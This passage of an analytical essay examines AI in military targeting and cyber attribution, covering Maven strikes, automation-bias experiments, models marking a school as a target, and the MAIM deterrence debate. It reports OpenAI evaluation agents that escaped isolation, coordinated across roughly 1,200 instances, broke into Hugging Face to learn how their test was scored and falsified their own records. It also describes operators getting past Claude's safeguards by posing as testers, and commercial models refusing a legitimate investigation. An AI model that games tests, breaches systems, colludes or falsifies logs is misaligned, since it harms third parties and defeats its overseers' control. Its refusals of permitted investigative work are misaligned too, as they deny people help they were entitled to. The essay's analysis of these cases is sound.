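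ACLED, which collects data on armed conflicts, dates the campaign's escalation to July 2017, five months before Maven arrived in Somalia. The number of US troops there rose from a few dozen in April to more than 500 in November. The Intercept (2019) reported that Amnesty International blamed the broader mandate for incidents such as a strike on 12 November 2017 that killed three civilian men. Maven cannot have contributed to that strike, because it had not yet reached Somalia.

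US Africa Command, which runs the campaign, counted 35 strikes in 2017 and 47 in 2018, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019). The command also objected that al-Shabaab, the armed group it was fighting, had used old or doctored footage and pressured civilians into making false claims. This is reason to doubt some of the reported deaths, but it would explain the increase only if false claims became more common. Journalists and monitors may also have recorded more of the deaths in 2018 and 2019 because the campaign was attracting more attention.

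According to Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia*, a separate investigation by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism reviewed 884 air operations in those countries and also linked the civilian toll to the rules for authorising strikes. The investigation used Airwars data too, so it is not an independent check on the death counts.

It is also unclear how many of the 153 later strikes used Maven. The troops in Somalia disconnected it at first, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI. Software meant to find more targets faster would be expected to increase the number of strikes, but so would looser rules. To isolate the software's effect, researchers would need to compare strikes with and without it under the same rules. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians. The Somalia figures do not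 support that claim, but they also do not establish that Maven caused the additional deaths.

### The van near Barisha and the car in Kabul

One strike can be linked to Maven more directly. In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most US surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it.

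A man named Barakat later told the US broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been in the vehicle on their way home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results.

If Barakat's account is right, Maven identified the vehicle correctly and people misjudged what it was doing there. An accuracy test would count the detection as a success. Without the detection, the commander might never have known about the vehicle, so better detection can expose more people to mistaken judgements about intent. There is no public information about what else the commander knew.

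Kraus quotes a member of the Maven team who argued the opposite about the 2021 Kabul strike, in which Maven played no part. He claimed that the ten victims would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone video feeds sooner. Software that detects people might have drawn attention to the child visible two minutes before the launch. But the strike team would also have had to abandon its belief that the driver was a bomber.

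### How reviewers respond to advice

Manson's book describes an officer who approved Maven's conclusions in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." *What is Human in Judgment?* describes an experiment that measured how readily people change their minds when software disagrees with them. In May 2025 the researchers tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy.

The cadets used the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft from partly obscured images, with either seven or ten seconds for each. They gave an answer, usually received advice, and could then change their answer.

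The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that source had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right or wrong. In a control condition, the participants received no advice.

The comparison group came from an earlier study by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who also wrote the West Point paper with a third researcher. In 2022 they gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including China and Russia, and published the results in 2024. They found that automation bias followed a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. The West Point comparison used only the 702 participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

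The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice.

| | West Point cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

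The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the trials, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it and the public 18.2%, according to the researchers' statistical model, which accounts for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. The difference may be due to military education, as the researchers suggest, but the cadets also differed from the public in ways the model did not account for, and they took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar.

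The researchers call the rejection of correct advice "algorithm aversion" and conclude that it was much more common than automation bias. Their figures of about 45% for algorithm aversion are probably too high. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, which should have happened about half the time. But their analysis includes 516 easier trials, and cadets would have received AI advice of any kind in only about 524, so it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with them. A cadet who answered correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed would then count as having rejected correct advice.

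A rough correction assumes that half the AI's advice was right and that participants' first answers were as accurate as in practice. On these assumptions, cadets were wrong and the AI was right in about 60 trials, and cadets would have kept their wrong answer in about half of them. The public would have kept theirs in about 80% of such trials. These estimates are very uncertain, especially for the cadets, but they suggest that people often ignore correct advice from a machine.

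Rejecting a correct identification can also kill people. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source was described as extensively tested. Whether the advice came from an AI or a human made no significant difference. The researchers regard this as well-calibrated trust, and outside the experiment it often would be. But in the experiment, the source described as well tested was wrong as often as the untested one. The cadets couldn't have known this, so a misleading statement about a system's testing could mislead well-trained reviewers too.

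The experiment's design probably made automation bias less likely than it would be in a real targeting office. Participants answered before they saw the AI's advice, whereas Lavender's reviewers reportedly started from names the program had already marked. The AI was also wrong half the time, and the paper cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

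The experiment also tested only whether people followed bad advice. It could not test whether they missed a problem because the software did not flag it, the mistake some staff reportedly made before the Minab strike.

### Language models in simulated command decisions

Language models can recommend targets as well as describe them. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises in three regions with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. The models played the countries involved and chose their actions over many turns. Drinkall recorded how often they attacked civilian or dual-use objects and gave each attack a simulated value for civilian casualties.

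All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. The average casualty value rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. The models may have become more tolerant of civilian harm as the crises went on, or the escalating scenarios may have made more destructive options seem more appropriate.

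This benchmark measures which targets the models selected, not whether they could recognise them. A model can identify a civilian building correctly and still recommend bombing it, and better image recognition would not prevent that. The study compares the models with one another, not with military officers, so it does not show whether replacing officers with these models would increase civilian harm. All three models are now old, and none had been adapted for military use. Drinkall presents the study as a proof of concept and a method for testing systems before armed forces use them.

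### Current models and the school in Minab

*Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, tested whether newer models could recognise targets in drone and satellite images. It covered 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026). These were general-purpose models, unlike Maven's specialised image-recognition software.

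In one test, the researchers used public satellite images of the Minab school from 2024 and 2025, which showed the wall separating it from the military compound. They asked the models to mark military targets, sometimes no more than three. The researchers counted an error when a model put a box over the school or a point inside its outline, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*.

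Claude Opus 5.5 performed worst, marking the school in 22 of 32 trials (69%), according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială ar putea încurca civilii cu țintele militare*. OpenAI's models never marked it in the standard version of the test. When the researchers described the task differently, three of OpenAI's models marked it in 28%, 34% and 41% of trials, while Claude's rate barely changed, at 72%. OpenAI's perfect score in the standard version therefore does not show that its models could reliably recognise the school.

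Asking a model for military targets also implies that the image contains some. A model asked for three targets may include a doubtful building to complete the list, much as KGB officers reported doubtful warning signs because Moscow had asked for them. A fairer test would include some images with no military targets and accept "none" as an answer.

The test used one school, so repeating it 32 times improves the estimate of how Claude treats that school but shows little about how often Claude mistakes other schools for bases. The test also did not measure how many real military sites the models found, which matters because a model could avoid marking any school by marking nothing.

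In simulated scenarios, the models also regularly misidentified civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers as military targets, according to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*. Anthropic responded that the tests measured Claude's image recognition, not its performance in any real military operation. The company also said that today's most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons.

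The results weaken Albergotti's argument that AI would have been unlikely to make the same mistake, though they do not show that Claude was involved in the real strike. He assumed that the software could also search the internet, whereas the models in Vals AI's satellite test judged from images.

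## Naming the attacker in cyberspace

The models in Vals AI's satellite test had a picture of the building they were judging, but people who investigate a cyberattack rarely see the attacker. They work from traces on the victim's computers, and a careful intruder can choose some of those traces. A government that wants to retaliate, or to disable an attacker's computers before the next attack, may know exactly how the intruder got in and still blame the wrong country.

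### The evidence investigators use

Attribution usually begins by comparing a new intrusion with earlier ones. Security companies and intelligence agencies group intrusions that share tools, servers and habits, and give each group a name. The United States ties the hackers known as "Lazarus", for example, to North Korea's government. Anyone who blames North Korea for a new attack because it resembles earlier Lazarus attacks is judging both that the same hackers were responsible and that they work for North Korea. An error in either judgement could put the blame on the wrong state.

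| Evidence | What it can suggest | How an attacker can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Code that matches earlier malware | The same programmers, or people who share tools with them | Copy code from another group |
| Servers, web addresses and accounts | A link to earlier attacks that used them | Rent them under a false name or take over someone else's |
| Working hours and language settings | A time zone or a country | Work odd hours, change the settings or automate the work |
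| Choice of victims | Who stood to gain | Attack extra victims as a distraction |
| Secret sources, such as intercepted messages and informants | Who gave the orders | Feed false information to a source they have discovered |

Code is among the easiest evidence to fake, because anyone who obtains a group's malware can copy parts of it. Servers and accounts are harder to fake, because an impostor would need control of one the group had used. Attackers also run them for months, and reusing one account by mistake can link two operations.

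Secret sources can provide an independent check on technical traces. In 2018 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant reported that Dutch intelligence had broken into the network of a Russian hacking group in 2014 and watched its members through a security camera. But a government that publishes such evidence is likely to lose the source. The public therefore tends to be shown the technical traces, which are easier to fake, and told that better evidence exists.

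Investigators can also misidentify an attacker by assuming that only one was involved in a break-in. Microsoft's *One intrusion, two cyberattackers* (2026) describes a case in which the company's response team compared records from user accounts, computers and cloud services. With help from Microsoft's intelligence analysts, the team found two attackers in the same network at the same time. An investigator who had treated them as one could have blamed one attacker's sponsor for what the other did.

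AI weakens some of the older clues to an attacker's identity. Amazon Web Services examined a tool that an intruder had used to explore victims' networks and found signs that AI had helped write it, including comments that merely repeated function names. Unrelated attackers who use the same model may produce code with the same traits, so these traits reveal less about the author than a programmer's own quirks would. Software agents can also run through the night, so their hours of activity are a poor guide to where their operator lives.

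### Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware that researchers named Olympic Destroyer disabled the organisers' Wi-Fi and website. Technicians had restored most services by the next morning. AI had no known part in the attack or the investigation.

North Korea was an obvious suspect because it had attacked South Korean networks before, although it had also sent athletes to these Games. The part of the malware that destroyed files resembled a tool used by Lazarus. Other researchers found fragments that resembled the work of Chinese groups. Talos, Cisco's security research arm, warned in late February that some of these resemblances might be false flags.

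The Russian security company Kaspersky then found proof that one of the clues in Olympic Destroyer had been planted. Microsoft's programming tools leave a hidden record of their versions in the Windows programs they build. The record in Olympic Destroyer exactly matched one from Lazarus malware and nothing else in Kaspersky's collection, so it seemed to be strong evidence that Lazarus was responsible. But the record listed tools from the 1990s, while the program contained features that only much newer tools produce. Someone had copied the record from the Lazarus malware into the new program.

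A Russian company might have had reasons to influence who was blamed, but other researchers had copies of the malware and could check the finding. Discovery of the forgery discredited the best evidence against North Korea but did not identify the forger. In principle, North Korea could have planted a detectable forgery to make itself look framed.

Other evidence pointed to Russia, whose team the International Olympic Committee had banned over doping. Andy Greenberg reported in Wired that a researcher at the security company FireEye had traced related malicious documents to a web address that hackers had used against US state election boards in 2016. Within weeks of the attack, US officials told The Washington Post that Russian military intelligence was responsible. The formal accusation came in October 2020, 32 months after the attack, when the United States charged six of the agency's officers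 and Britain publicly blamed the agency. Russia denied responsibility.

A rough calculation with invented figures shows how much the possibility of forgery matters. Suppose investigators gave North Korea a one-in-five chance of being responsible before they looked at the code. Suppose the matching record would appear in 90% of genuine North Korean attacks and, by coincidence, in 1% of all others. Finding it would raise the chance to 96%. But if one in five other attackers would plant the record to frame North Korea, finding it would raise the chance only to 52%. Any clue loses value in this way once attackers know that investigators rely on it.

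### GTG-1002 and evidence that outsiders cannot see

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a spying campaign run largely by its model Claude. It attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002. Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*, a law firm's summary of the announcement, says Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation on its own. The targets were about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators got past Claude's safety features by posing as a cybersecurity firm testing defences.

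Anthropic's report described the stages of the campaign and how the operators divided the work with Claude. It explained little of how the company had connected the operators to the Chinese state. It also left out the technical indicators, such as server addresses and file signatures, that security companies normally publish so that others can look for the same intruder. Critics in the security industry objected that nobody outside the company could check its conclusion.

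The criticism of the attribution is fair. Anthropic was better placed to establish that someone had used Claude for an attack than to identify the attacker, because it held the operators' instructions to the model. Those instructions show what the operators wanted done but not who employed them, and the operators had already lied to Claude about who they were. The targets fit state espionage, but states other than China would also spy on such organisations.

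Anthropic may have had good reasons for secrecy, such as protecting the victims or hiding its detection methods from the attackers, but these would not have prevented a confidential review by another company or agency. Some researchers have proposed international attribution bodies partly for this purpose. Anthropic also sells AI for cyber defence and has argued for tighter controls on chip exports to China. These interests make an outside review more valuable, though they don't make the attribution false. Without such a review, readers have only Anthropic's own assessment of "high confidence", based on evidence they haven't seen.

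### Four days without a suspect at Hugging Face

People chose the targets for GTG-1002, but in July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that nobody had told them to attack. AI agents are language models that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps, and Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an "autonomous AI agent system" had carried out the whole intrusion. The company had told law enforcement, but it named no suspect and did not know which model was involved.

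A technical report by OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, shows how the attribution changed over the next few days.

| Date in July | What happened | Whom the investigators suspected |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | Nobody yet |
| 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the breach | An unknown attacker using AI |
| 17 | OpenAI, a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected its data | OpenAI was treating itself as a possible victim |
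| 19 | An alert led OpenAI to unexpected behaviour in one of its own tests | Its own agents, but only for activity inside OpenAI |
| 20 | The two companies compared evidence | OpenAI's agents |
| 21 | OpenAI announced the connection | OpenAI's agents |

Hugging Face did not publicly blame any state, criminal group or company during this period. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported on 20 July that there was still no public attribution. But Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, seems to have assumed that people had started the attack. He said his staff had probably caught it "before the initiating humans were put in the loop" (quoted in Forlini, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, 2026). The same article reports that the company believed no human had initiated the attack, so the company may not have reached a settled view.

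Hugging Face's disclosure mentioned two possible kinds of model, a commercial one whose safeguards someone had defeated or a freely downloadable one without restrictions. Neither was right, because the agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI research model, both of which OpenAI itself was running with reduced safeguards to measure their hacking ability. Investigators who considered only the two possibilities in the disclosure would have missed the answer, however accurately they judged which of the two was more likely.

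The agents' software appeared to come from security research. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, quotes Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf as saying that the intruder browsed cybersecurity datasets and ignored anything a human attacker could sell. In hindsight, these clues suggest a test that had escaped its limits, but at the time they could equally have suggested a criminal who used research software and wanted to learn more about hacking.

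The accounts and servers the agents used could have led investigators to innocent people. The agents used login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, stored material in an account belonging to another company's customer, and relayed some of their activity through a program that a customer was running on the cloud service Modal. A government that traced the attack to the owner of one of these accounts or programs and stopped there would have blamed someone who had nothing to do with it.

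Records from both companies linked the breach to OpenAI. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had left in the outside storage account. Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of them because of the breach. It also reported that its investigation had turned up the same storage account and the name of an internal OpenAI server. An attacker trying to frame OpenAI could have planted the server's name, but OpenAI's own records and admission are much harder to explain that way, because OpenAI had good reason to avoid blame.

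OpenAI might have made the connection sooner. On 27 June staff traced suspicious network activity to an earlier run of the same test, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July staff found that someone had taken administrator-level control of an internal server, and took it offline. OpenAI accepts that it could have responded faster to some early signals. Although some of its staff had this information, OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the risk to its own data.

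### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI first explained its agents' attack on Hugging Face by saying they wanted secret information to "cheat the evaluation" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, 2026). Hugging Face later came to believe something similar, that the agents meant to "steal the test solutions" instead of solving the problems themselves (Schneier, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

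Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give a different motive in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They carried out the investigation for METR, which evaluates AI systems, with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test that required them to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks were accidentally impossible.

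Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within hours of setting up their message board, they had worked out how to produce the flags without exploiting anything. But they believed the scoring program would check the record of their work and disqualify any agent that had obtained a flag improperly. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built a check for improperly obtained flags.

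Wijk and colleagues' account deserves more weight than Hugging Face's on this point. Hugging Face had reconstructed about 17,600 of the attacker's actions, whereas Wijk and colleagues also had the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. But they spent only six days at OpenAI and relied on data it supplied. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they mentioned every removal that was important to their conclusions. The agents had also learned to falsify their records by making it look as if they had run a different command, and about 7% of the transcripts contained such falsifications. All the examples the investigators saw were small.

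The disagreement about motive is narrow, because both explanations involve cheating on a test and neither involves a government, a criminal group or any wish to harm Hugging Face. But an outsider who saw only the intrusion could easily have inferred one of these, because the agents found unknown software flaws, coordinated their work over several days and used other people's accounts. OpenAI's report compares their behaviour to coordinated attacks by traditional hackers. An analyst who took this skill as a sign of a hostile state would have made the same kind of mistake as those who inferred Iraq's intentions from what its aluminium tubes could do.

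### Responsibility without a hostile sponsor

Some experts disputed that the AI had acted alone. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that switching off safeguards "is a human decision". Jake Williams, a security specialist, called the episode a failure of control, according to Tom's Hardware. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University stressed instead that the agents seemed to have chosen and carried out the hack without direction. These views are compatible, since OpenAI was responsible for the conditions of the test even though nobody there chose the target.

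The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Delangue said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Two American companies could settle this by sharing records. If the agents had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, Chinese investigators might have correctly traced the attack to OpenAI but wrongly concluded that Washington had ordered it. Retaliation is meant to make an opponent reconsider its plans, but Washington would not have planned this attack.

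Waiting for a better attribution also allowed the intrusions to continue. On 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI's agents were still breaking into more of OpenAI's own systems. The company stopped the active tests after investigating that day's alert, and had stopped all training and use of the main model by 25 July. Telling the people running the agents was the quickest way to end the danger, but that required knowing who they were.

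### Language models as investigators

Language models already help with parts of this work. Attribution is one of the objectives of the FBI's cyber strategy of September 2026, and the bureau plans to use AI tools to support it, according to CyberScoop's *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries*. Hugging Face used models to detect the July breach and then to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The models reconstructed the timeline, listed the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoys in hours instead of the usual days, but this did not reveal who was behind the attack. The commercial models the company tried first refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it used a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers.

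Working out what intruders want is harder for the software too. Wijk and colleagues had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable". The program that sorted the agents' messages was especially poor at distinguishing attempts to trick the scorer from those to tamper with logs, so the investigators combined the two categories. They had this difficulty even with access to the messages themselves, which investigators of an ordinary intrusion seldom have.

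In *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025) tested three models on 350 threat reports, which security companies write about attacks. The models did not perform well enough on reports of realistic length, and they were inconsistent and overconfident. Examples and extra training helped only partly. The models are now old, and newer ones may do better, but overconfidence is a serious fault in a tool that helps decide whom to blame.

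Even a good score on such a test can be misleading. The "correct" answers usually come from earlier attributions by companies and governments, so a model that repeats their mistakes is scored as correct. Its training data may also have included the reports containing those attributions. And a program that had learned to connect attacks through hidden build records might have misattributed Olympic Destroyer, whose forged record matched Lazarus's exactly.

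A test limited to known hacking groups leaves out cases like Hugging Face. Suppose known groups carried out 90 of 100 attacks and somebody new carried out the other 10. A model that always names a known group, and is right about 80% of those groups' attacks, would be right 72 times and accuse the wrong party 28 times, but its published error rate would be 20%. To measure the errors this test misses, researchers would have to include attacks by unknown parties and count "I don't know" as a correct answer for those attacks.

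## Acting against suspected misuse of AI

Once OpenAI knew that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, it could stop them itself. A government that suspects a dangerous AI project in a rival country has no such control. It can negotiate, threaten or attack, and it may have to choose without knowing what the rival's computers are doing.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose the best-known plan for using threats to deter states from seeking sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They argue that a state with such control could dominate every other state, so its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. A state that expected this would have little reason to try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured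 destruction of nuclear strategy.

A state following the plan would watch its rivals' AI projects and tell them what it would not tolerate. Hendrycks's main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research without people. If a rival started one, the state would first sabotage it covertly, for example by interfering with the training of a model. If that failed, it would escalate to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and eventually threats against targets unrelated to AI, giving the rival a chance to stop at each step.

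Hendrycks and colleagues call this "preventive sabotage". "Preventive" is usually the right word, because the feared harm would come only after the project had succeeded and its owner had turned it against others. In a later defence of the plan, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) call it preemption and compare it to US action against Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that states would see a rival's sole control of superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence. Sabotage at the last moment might count as pre-emptive, but it would leave the least time to check the intelligence.

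Before acting, a state would need to know where the project was, who controlled it, what the computers were doing and how close the work was to giving its owner a decisive advantage. It would also need to know whether damaging the site would stop the project, since developers can keep copies of a model elsewhere.

### One data centre, three possible uses

The location and size of a large data centre are fairly easy to establish. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* reports estimates by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory for eleven AI sites in the United States and China. A site in Indiana that Amazon runs for Anthropic draws about 751 megawatts, has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and uses an estimated 458,000 litres of cooling water. Analysts can use such figures to judge roughly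 how much computing a site can do, but they need other evidence to establish what it is being used for.

Suppose analysts are assessing a 300-megawatt data center in a rival country. It could be running finished models for customers, training an ordinary model, or training one capable of taking over AI research. The analysts initially put the chances at 60%, 38% and 2%, respectively. All three uses need the same chips, buildings and cooling, so satellite images, purchase records and average power draw would not change these estimates.

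The pattern of power use over time might help distinguish training from serving customers. Customers use a service more at some hours than at others, while a training run can keep most of the chips busy for weeks. Suppose analysts see steady power use, and suppose it is four times as likely with either kind of training as with serving customers. An informant then reports that the staff are automating AI research. Suppose such a report is ten times as likely if it is true as if the site is doing either of the other things.

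| Evidence so far | Serving customers | Training an ordinary model | Training a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| Chip purchases, satellite images, average power draw | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| Steady power use | 27% | 69% | 4% |
| Informant's report | 21% | 52% | 27% |

All these figures are invented, but they show why outside observation helps so little. Steady power use makes it more likely that the site is training a model but doesn't indicate what kind, so an ordinary model remains 19 times as likely as a dangerous one. Only the informant's report helps distinguish the two, and even with it, an attack on the site would have an almost three in four chance of being a mistake.

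Real operators would make the problem harder because they can fill quiet hours with other work, which makes a site that serves customers look like one that trains models. The thousands of AI researchers in Hendrycks's example would also spend much of their time running an existing model, as a site that serves customers does. A site could switch from serving customers to AI research overnight without a new building or chip.

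There may not be a clear difference between an ordinary and a dangerous model during training. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay giving his own views for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis argues that a model trained to be good at programming will probably also be better at AI research. Developers cannot reliably predict how good it will be, and they can improve it considerably after training by giving it tools. A foreign intelligence service could hardly be sure of a model's abilities when its own developers are not.

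### The data-centre attacks of 2026

Attacks in 2026 show that striking a data centre can harm people who have nothing to do with its suspected purpose. On 1 March, early in the war with Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was also damaged, and Help Net Security attributed this to debris from a downed drone. In September Amazon said it could not restore data stored only at two of the sites, though most customers had recovered using backups or copies elsewhere.

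In early October Ukrainian drones disabled three data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian internet company. Russians had trouble sending emails, making payments and finding their way around, as Connor Martin describes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. At least two of the sites ran ordinary cloud services as well as AI, so calling them AI facilities would be accurate but incomplete. The al-Shifa factory in Sudan posed the same dual-use problem.

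The Iranian strikes were acts of war, and Ukraine was retaliating for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres. There is no sign that either country was trying to pre-empt the misuse of AI. Martin thinks the Ukrainian strikes will probably set back Russian AI because the Yandex sites held American-designed chips that Russia cannot easily replace. But he expects little effect on the global AI race, in which Russia is far behind.

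### False alarms and missed projects

Critics of MAIM mostly accept that states would be tempted to sabotage each other's projects, but doubt that states could tell when to do it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines US intelligence noticing that China is stockpiling advanced chips. The US concludes that China is close to superintelligence and sabotages its data centres, but the chips were for a national cloud-computing service.

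States could also miss a real project if they looked only for large stocks of chips. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to develop than leading American ones and needed less infrastructure. DeepSeek credited better algorithms, among other things. Senior US officials said R1 had surprised them. Arnold infers that analysts should also track algorithms, data, talent and energy. This would help catch small projects, but a longer list of warning signs also produces more false alarms, as the KGB's list did.

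Fear of missing a project could make a false alarm more dangerous. Arnold describes a spiral in which each government expects the other to attack if it suspects a breakthrough, and so wants to attack first. Sabotage would also help the attacker win the race, so the victim would have reason to doubt that prevention was the real motive. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash consider both securing the advantages of advanced AI and denying them to a rival as reasons for war.

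Soon after the plan appeared, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned of the risk of premature attacks in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They also argue, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that the threat might not deter anyone. A state that gave up its AI project would lose about as much as one whose project a rival destroyed, so it might as well try. Abecassis adds that sabotage would probably only delay a project, because developers can return to an earlier copy of the model. Even the computer worm Stuxnet probably destroyed only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have. In the war games Abecassis has seen, which he admits are a small sample, no amount of spying, hacking or bombing stopped AI development.

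Abecassis has a more fundamental objection to the plan's inspections, which Hendrycks and colleagues say states could demand by threatening to attack. A threat to punish a forbidden project works only if the state making it can detect such a project, and the state wants inspections because it cannot. Abecassis thinks threats against other targets could avoid this problem, but they would be much more dangerous.

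Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor intelligence could lead to early or mistaken attacks. They argue that the danger comes from the race for superintelligence, not from MAIM, and that talks, warnings and inspections would reduce it. They also think an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to respond. And they see no need for precise red lines. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down the grid.

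Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) are right that states might attack each other's AI projects even if nobody had proposed MAIM. Their comparison with the power grid is weaker, because everyone would know if the grid failed, even if nobody had agreed beforehand how much damage was too much. A recursion, in which AI systems carry out the research that improves AI, could run for weeks in a building that looked the same as before, so the two governments might disagree about whether it was happening.

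Gradual escalation makes a mistake less harmful. Covert sabotage that ruins a month of training need not kill anyone, and if the target was harmless, the attacker can stop there. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want early sabotage to send a message, even though they say MAIM does not depend on the victim knowing who was responsible. A company that blames a failed training run on a software fault will not get the message, and if it blames the wrong country, the sabotage may start a different conflict.

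They go further and say that a rival that hardened its data centres and refused inspections would give "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. Iraq is a counterexample, since it obstructed inspectors for years even though it had destroyed its weapons. AI companies also have ordinary reasons to keep people out, such as protecting their models from theft. Hardening could also remove the mildest options for deterrence. If projects became resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missiles alone, a situation that *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes as dangerously unstable.

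Some critics would change what states threaten or promise. Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND researchers, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* for mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats to attack. Abecassis would keep deterrence but set the threshold much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the number of them in one place. Observers would then have to measure a site's size, which is far easier than guessing its purpose. But states would have to agree to give up large data centres doing harmless work, and with them some of the benefits of advanced AI.

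### Checking what the chips are doing

Better verification could distinguish between some of the three uses of the imagined site. The methods range from outside observation, which is possible now, to inspections that no rival states have yet agreed to.

| Method | What it could separate | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power data | Large sites from small ones, sometimes training from serving customers | Available now |
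| Chips that report their location | Known sites from hidden ones, but none of the three uses | Early development |
| Chips with restricted operating modes | Training from serving customers, if owners cannot remove the restriction | Proposed |
| Records of training that inspectors can rerun | An honest account of a training run from a false one | Proposed |
| Tests of the model itself | Ordinary models from dangerous ones, within the limits of the tests | Possible if the developer cooperates |

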